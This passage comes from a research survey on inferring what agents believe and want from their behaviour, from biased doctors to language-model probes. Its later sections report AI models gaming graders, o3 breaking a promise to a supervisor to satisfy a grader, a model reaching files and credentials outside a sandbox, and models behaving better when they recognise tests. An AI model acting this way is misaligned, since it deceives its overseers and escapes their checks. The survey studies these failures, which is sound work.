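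These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design one in which the correct explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language in which basic operations are short.

They also argue that the correct explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, but this is only a conjecture. One reason they give is that the correct explanation would have to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found an explicit method for separating aims from mistakes in thousands of years of thinking about human rationality. The lack of a method is fairly weak evidence, but the problem of reversed rewards arises even if the conjecture is false.

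A reader may object that nobody would seriously believe the doctor wants to misdiagnose her patients. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and that their judgments often match. They conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. Such assumptions make inference possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

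The result also leaves it possible to predict behaviour, since all the competing explanations produce the same actions. The shortest program for the doctor's policy might well keep a running total of the evidence and compare it with a threshold. But someone still has to decide whether that total represents her belief or something else, such as her boredom with testing.

### Which assumptions are enough

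Jarrett and colleagues get around this result by fixing the rewards in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines how little an analyst needs to assume.

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This makes a planner that produces a fixed list of actions a poor explanation, because it would need a new list for every environment. But a planner that reverses the rewards can do so in every environment, so watching someone in many environments does not solve the problem by itself. They therefore also assume either that the analyst knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

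They tested these assumptions on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, drawn to nearby temptations, or overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how the agents planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as each agent did. They scored the inferred rewards by the share of the maximum true reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred ones.

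| Assumption about the agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| They are optimal | 67.0% |
| They are noisy but otherwise rational | 79.7% |
| They plan alike everywhere, and their rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| They plan alike everywhere and are close to optimal | 86.4% |
| They plan alike everywhere | 2.6% |

When the method assumed only that agents plan the same way everywhere, the rewards it inferred were practically useless. Yet this version was the best at predicting what agents would do after the researchers moved the walls. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that also assumed agents were near-optimal. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that failed to identify what the agent wanted.

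Learning how agents plan also introduces error, because the network only approximates planning. Replacing the network trained on known rewards with an exact planner that assumed no bias raised the score for the optimal agent from 87% to 98%. Even for the overconfident agent, whose false belief about its own moves resembles the doctor's mistake, the exact planner scored 97.5% and the network 82%.

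But the exact planner scored 9% for an otherwise optimal agent with noise, so its assumption was far from safe. The task also penalised mistakes only lightly, because an agent with a mild bias usually still walks to the best square, and an analyst who knows where that square is gets most of the reward. That would not be enough for a hospital that wants to know what a doctor believes.

Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can help an analyst. They also proved that, in extreme cases, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their rewards, while a biased person's behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could.

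### What competent agents reveal about the world

An observer can learn much more from an agent's behaviour if the agent is known to be competent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the agent has to make good decisions in one environment and after many kinds of change to it, and it knows about each change before it acts.

Levine explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Treatment B cures 60% of patients whether or not they have a hidden factor, and treatment A can cure only patients who have it. The observer changes how common the factor is and watches when the agent switches from B to A. If it switches when 75% of patients have the factor, the two treatments must look equally good to it at that point, so it must believe that A cures 80% of patients with the factor (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6).

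The calculation works only if the observer knows what the agent wants. If the agent values a cure by A one-third more than a cure by B, perhaps because A has fewer side effects, the same switch means it thinks A cures only 60% of those patients. This is another form of the problem of state-dependent utility.

By repeating the procedure with many changes, an observer can reconstruct a model of all the causes that affect the agent's rewards. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always makes the best possible decision, the reconstructed model is exactly right, apart from rare coincidences. If its decisions fall slightly short, the model is slightly wrong. The theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, and it doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

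*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the idea to agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The observer in effect offers the agent bets. For example, the agent can go left and try to make an action produce a certain result at most 30 times out of 100, or go right and try to make it happen more than 30 times. The observer varies this number, and the point at which the agent changes direction shows how likely it thinks the result is.

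Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the theorem. If the agent achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If P is 30% and n is 101, a perfect agent's behaviour reveals P to within 6.5 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, its behaviour reveals P to within 20 points for the same n. For that agent, the margin falls to 2 points if n is 10,001.

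The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and does not choose at random. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but agents that choose at random must now achieve at least half the best possible success rate. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the observer needs far fewer goals than the original proof used.

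The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent has to know the real probabilities to choose the better bet, even though it may never find out whether it won. After the first step, moving at random is as good as any other strategy, because nothing penalises delay. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent sees, the agent could be optimal without knowing how the world works. It is an open question which parts of the world an observer could then reconstruct.

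These theorems don't help with the biased doctor, because she isn't competent in the required sense. Suppose she can bet either that the test will miss at most k of the next 100 ill patients or that it will miss more. She believes the miss rate is 20%, so at k = 30 she will confidently bet on "at most 30". Since the true rate is 40%, she will win about 2.5% of the time, while the other bet would win about 97.5%.

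But we could still use the method to learn what she believes. If she only wants to win, she will switch bets at around k = 20. We need to assume the agent is competent only to conclude that its beliefs are also true. When we study biased beliefs, that conclusion is in doubt, and being able to offer the bets and knowing what the agent wants matter more.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Observers often can't offer bets or change the environment at will. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict about an AI system in new conditions after seeing it only in familiar ones. They assume the system maximises a known reward and is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment match what happens there. This might be reasonable for a system trained there by reinforcement learning.

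In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system can't tell which type it is treating.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Poor | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Poor | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Good | Works | Works |
| 5 | Poor | Fails | Fails |

B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the system prescribes B. Suppose all the patients start taking another drug, which gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does when their blood pressure is good.

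Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that both fit everything observed so far. In one, treatment A would now work for 20% of patients and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. A grounded system could have learned either model, so we can't predict which treatment it will prescribe.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. If the system has no further information about the patient, and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, it will certainly not choose treatment d* if for some other treatment d:

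P(z) E_d[Y | z] − ( P(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P(z) ) > 0

P(z) is the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, and E_d[Y | z] is how often treatment d worked for them. For everyone else, the formula uses the worst possible result for d and the best possible result for d*. If d still does better, it is better than d* in every model that fits the data. If no treatment d passes this test, d* is as good a choice as any in at least one model that fits the data.

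In the example, comparing B with A gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and comparing A with B gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, and B had worked for 80% of them and A for 30%, the first comparison would give 0.72 − (0.27 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the observer could rule out A. The result can never be more than 2P(z) − 1, so an observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients were already in the new condition.

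Observing the system in several environments where it is grounded narrows the possibilities. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is.

Even in familiar conditions, behaviour does not reveal all of a system's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that it can never show whether a system thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. It reveals a little more about whether the system thinks it is doing harm. In the example, the same results are consistent with the system believing that B harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40% of patients by denying them a treatment that would have worked.

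### When the agent is only roughly right

Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that are not perfectly grounded or that pursue a slightly different goal. The table shows how much higher the system might consider B's success rate than A's after the change in blood pressure.

| What the observer assumes | B's advantage over A |
|---|---|
| The system is grounded | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Its probabilities are within 0.1 of the true ones | −0.55 to 0.88 |
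| It is grounded but has its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the recorded outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It is grounded, but its idea of health may be unrelated to the recorded outcome | −1 to 1 |

The range in the second row is slightly too narrow because it was estimated by trying random probabilities close to the true ones. Direct calculation gives −0.6 to 0.9. It is harder to rule anything out when the system notices only large differences between decisions. The range becomes narrower if the observer knows something about what causes what, such as which factors affect both blood pressure and recovery.

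Small errors in an agent's beliefs make prediction less precise, but not impossible. The lost precision matters little in this example, because the range in the first row was already too wide to rule out either treatment.

The doctor's beliefs are within the same margin of 0.1. Half of her patients are ill, and she is wrong by 20 percentage points about how often the test misses them, so her joint probabilities for a patient's condition and test result are off by exactly 0.1. But an analyst who knew only that they were within 0.1, and that any error concerned the miss rate, would have to allow for a believed miss rate from 20% to 60%. Two negative results could leave her from 90% to 50% sure that a patient was healthy. That range includes the right answer, but it also includes the 65% that is enough for the colleague who knows the true error rates.

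## Reading the beliefs of language-model agents

If a hospital can't tell from the records what a doctor believes, it can ask her. Developers can question a language model too, and they can also examine its internal activity while it decides. They can use both to check a belief inferred from the model's actions, though its actions, answers and internal activity don't always agree.

### Reports and probes

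A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether the model's character in a game is carrying a key. Researchers train the probe on examples where they know the answer, then test it on new examples. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

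This doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the prompt mentions a key, some trace of it will probably remain in the activations whether or not the key affects what the model does next.

Researchers usually train probes to predict the true state, which is a further drawback when studying biased beliefs. Suppose we could record the brain activity of the doctor who assumes the wrong miss rate, and we trained a probe to predict from it whether each patient was healthy. After two negative results, she is 90% sure that the patient is healthy. But only 69% of such patients are, so a well-trained probe would learn to output 69%. This would correct her bias instead of revealing it, and an analyst who took 69% for her belief would be using the state-based explanation again.

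Asking her avoids this problem, since nothing pulls her answer towards the truth. But answering a question differs from making a decision. A doctor might remember the right miss rate when asked but not think of it when she is with a patient. Similarly, a language model might work out a fact when asked, even if that fact played no part in its action, or it might give the answer the questioner seems to want.

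### Acting against a belief

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined actions, reports and probes. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, play a game in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole map as text, reasoned in words and moved one square. They recorded 200 games with 3,194 decisions.

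Their probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred the value it placed on each state from its moves, using a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks only one step ahead. They then calculated each move's *regret*, which is how much worse it was than the best move in each state, averaged over the states the model might believe it was in.

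Regret has two parts. If b is the belief, a is the chosen action and V(s, a) is the value of the state that a leads to from s, they are:

Belief–action gap = maxₐ′ E_b[V(s, a′)] − E_b[V(s, a)]

Value of knowing the state = E_b[maxₐ′ V(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E_b[V(s, a′)]

E_b is the average over states, weighted by the belief. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that a patient is healthy and has to decide now. She earns 1 point for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Her best choice is "healthy", which earns 0.75 on average. She would earn 1 if she knew the patient's condition, so the value of knowing the state is 0.25. If she says "healthy", her regret is 0.25 and comes entirely from uncertainty. If she says "ill", she earns 0.25 on average, which adds a belief–action gap of 0.5 to her regret.

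Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when they forced it to answer immediately. The last two columns of the table cover the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | All, without reasoning | All, after reasoning | New states, without reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
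| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

If the results are taken at face value, reasoning made the model less certain of the state but better at acting on what it believed. The probes also became less accurate, identifying the model's exact square in new states 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after.

It would be odd, though, for a model to lose track of its position while the map is in its context. The probes read only the last three tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt or of the reasoning. By the end of its reasoning the model has usually settled on a move, so those tokens may have less to do with its position. When the researchers asked the model about neighbouring walls in 15 positions, it answered correctly every time, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction.

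The size of the belief–action gap is also uncertain, because it depends on inferred values that fit the model's behaviour poorly. On positions not used for fitting, these values predicted 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the inferred values are wrong, a move that suits the model's actual values can look like a failure to act on its beliefs.

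Some gap would appear even if the values were right, because the fitted model assumes noisy choice. At the setting the researchers used (β = 1), an agent choosing between two actions one point apart takes the worse one 27% of the time, so its average gap is 0.27. The researchers also inferred the values by assuming that the agent knew its true position. That is reasonable when the map is visible, but in a game with hidden information, false beliefs would distort the inferred values, just as the doctor's false beliefs distort the threshold an analyst computes from the true error rates.

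Okcu and colleagues report a control that suggests the model had more information than it used. In a separate experiment on a four-room map, they trained the same kind of value model to predict the best move instead of the move the language model made. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 96%. Part of this difference is expected, because the best move depends only on the position, while the language model's moves are partly random.

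The most direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model tried to walk into a wall. When asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer using inverse planning would have inferred from each move that the model probably thought the way was clear.

Three cases picked from known failures can't show how common this is. The model also answered the question about the wall in a separate run, so the question itself may have made it notice the wall. But if the model already knew about the wall when it moved, it did not act on its belief, and inverse planning assumes that agents act on their beliefs, apart from some noise. An analyst can treat an occasional lapse as noise, but if a model regularly acted against what it knew, the analyst would infer a belief that fit the model's actions but that the model did not hold.

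### Changes of mind

To find out when the model made its decisions, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Across 1,276 decisions, it typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move six times on average. When the reasoning text included a clear decision, the model had almost always settled on that move earlier, typically by about 500 tokens.

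For a smaller set of decisions, the researchers also asked the model six questions about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door at each interruption. If the model changed its preferred move because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings, its answers should have changed too. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

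So most changes of mind did not come from corrected beliefs about these six facts, though they could have come from other beliefs. A model can have correct beliefs about which neighbouring squares are walls but be wrong about the route beyond them, or have correct beliefs about the whole map and still plan badly. The answers also helped somewhat to predict when the model was about to abandon a good move.

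Observing whether two things change together is weaker evidence than changing one of them, so the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with part of its reasoning from a different decision but kept the current map. The model then gave the other decision's move a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice also usually made it switch.

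Editing the activations did much less. A probe could predict fairly well how decisive the model was from the activations at the last few tokens of its reasoning. But when the researchers pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked 21% of the time at best. Okcu and colleagues point out that other edits might succeed, so the model may still have been using the information. The experiment does show that a probe can succeed without giving researchers a way to change what a model does.

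### Failing to take in an observation

The model that walked into a wall seems to have had the right information and acted against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* describes the opposite problem, in which agents act sensibly on a belief that the evidence has already contradicted. For example, an agent looking for a knife sees one on the table, then reasons that it still has to find a knife and searches elsewhere.

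The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents doing household tasks in a text game. They added a yes–no question, such as whether the key was in the box, to the agent's history. They then took the model's score for "yes" as the first word of its answer and subtracted its score for "no", which gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Some questions make "yes" more likely regardless of the history, so they subtracted the log-odds they got from asking the same question without any history.

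The researchers asked the agent what it believed at three moments. Before acting, it had no firm belief. After acting but before seeing the result, it was confident and wrong. Once it saw the result, its belief moved slightly towards the truth but was still wrong on average. The researchers call this *belief inertia*.

In the update formula, the agent relies too heavily on the prediction step and hardly makes the correction. A doctor with this bias would decide what a test will show when she orders it, and barely change her mind when she reads the result. An analyst could represent her with a subjective model in which tests are nearly uninformative, although she might say they are very accurate.

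The researchers selected cases in which the agent's reasoning had already overlooked the observation, so the experiment describes the failure but can't show how often it occurs. They found separately that overlooked observations were the main type of failure in the agents' unsuccessful attempts.

As a remedy, they had agents write down what they expected to see, compare it with what they saw, and then write a new belief before acting. The success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning rose from 71% to 79% on unfamiliar household tasks, and from 53% to 71% on unfamiliar tasks in a science game. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model, improved by 4 to 8 percentage points compared with acting without reasoning, but by only 1 to 3 compared with reasoning before each action. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning in general rather than from checking expectations.

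Another approach is to keep the belief outside the language model. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, wrote a program that tracks where an object might be. If the agent opens a drawer and finds it empty, the program sets that drawer's probability to zero and rescales the others. The agent can query the program for where the object probably is, and this option improved its performance. An observer can read these probabilities directly, but would still have to check whether the agent acts on them.

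### Installing a belief

The hospital could learn a lot by telling the doctor the true miss rate and watching what she did next. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by training it to believe something. They can also train two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to find out what models are trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's work, and the model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act the same way, so their goals are not identifiable from their behavior. They should act differently if they believe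 that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

Telling the model about a disagreement in the prompt is unreliable, because it may not believe the claim or may recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model:

1. They generated thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks while users prefer single ones.
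2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

The documents describe only what each party wants. If they also described AI models obeying the grader, the model might simply imitate them.

The second party is necessary because a belief about what one party wants can lead the model to believe that another party wants it too. In early experiments, the researchers installed only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Someone who saw only the change in style might have thought the model cared about European law.

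If R is the share of answers that use style f, the measure of reward-seeking is:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

"Logit" means log-odds. On this scale, a model that already uses a style 95% of the time can still show a large increase, even though its percentage can rise by only five points.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that this version had not learned its goal very well, and that the original model already favoured the grader. Even so,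 a slight lean towards the grader is only weak evidence that a model is trying to please it.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions tended to side more often with the grader against users, leadership or European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

One experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows the percentage of the time each copy broke its promise and the log-odds gap calculated from these percentages.

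| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests that could pass only if it used the tool, then made the promise and broke it. Both copies had the same task and were scored the same way, so what the grader actually rewarded cannot explain the difference between 87% and 9%.

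Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the late version had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none was adequate. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke its promise much less often after training on either set than it had before. This would affect both copies, so it matters more for the individual percentages than for the gap between them. None of the figures describes the o3 that the public used, which had safety training.

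The method also gave sensible results on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15.

Inverse planning often takes an agent's goal as given and infers its belief. Here, the researchers set the belief and inferred the goal, so they did not have to estimate both from the same behaviour. But they have to be sure that the model adopted the belief, and in some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents. A model that shows no gap may be indifferent to the grader or may not have thought of it.

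### Believing that it is a test

Developers often put a model in a staged situation to see whether it will misbehave. Its behavior may depend on whether it believes the situation is real.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks someone is testing it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 2.9% of tests overall. In ordinary use, where it suspects a test only 10% of the time, it will misbehave 18.1% of the time. Another model that misbehaves 2.9% of the time whatever it believes would get the same test results. An evaluator who ignores the models' beliefs can't tell the two apart, and will badly underestimate how often the first one misbehaves in ordinary use.

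In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model contained. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect a change in what the model believes about its situation.

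OpenAI's models raise the same difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's capabilities and risks, says the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra, said in a statement quoted by the publication Transformer that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

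Setting aside the runs in which a model says it suspects a test can miss runs in which the model holds that belief without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic, which monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In about 5% of the episodes sampled, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up.

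Developers have therefore tried to suppress a model's belief that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early attempt by Anthropic in 2025. The company found activity patterns for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger over training and appeared when the model read staged emails. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model voiced suspicion much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so the belief explained only part of its improvement.

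Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little.

However, suppressing a pattern may affect more than one belief. A model that no longer notices suspicious content could become less likely to recognise a test and also too trusting of a real criminal. That misplaced trust alone might explain why the model became more willing to help with misuse.

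These experiments also don't show why a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. It may be trying to pass, or the reason may be more innocent. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. Both explanations predict better behaviour in recognised tests, but a model that only needs reminding should also behave better when a real user brings up ethics.

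Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help with other tendencies that are hard to measure because models recognise tests. For instance, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of situation is always a test and another copy to believe that it is always real, then put both in that situation. A difference in their behaviour would show how much the belief affects what the model does, even if neither copy mentioned it.
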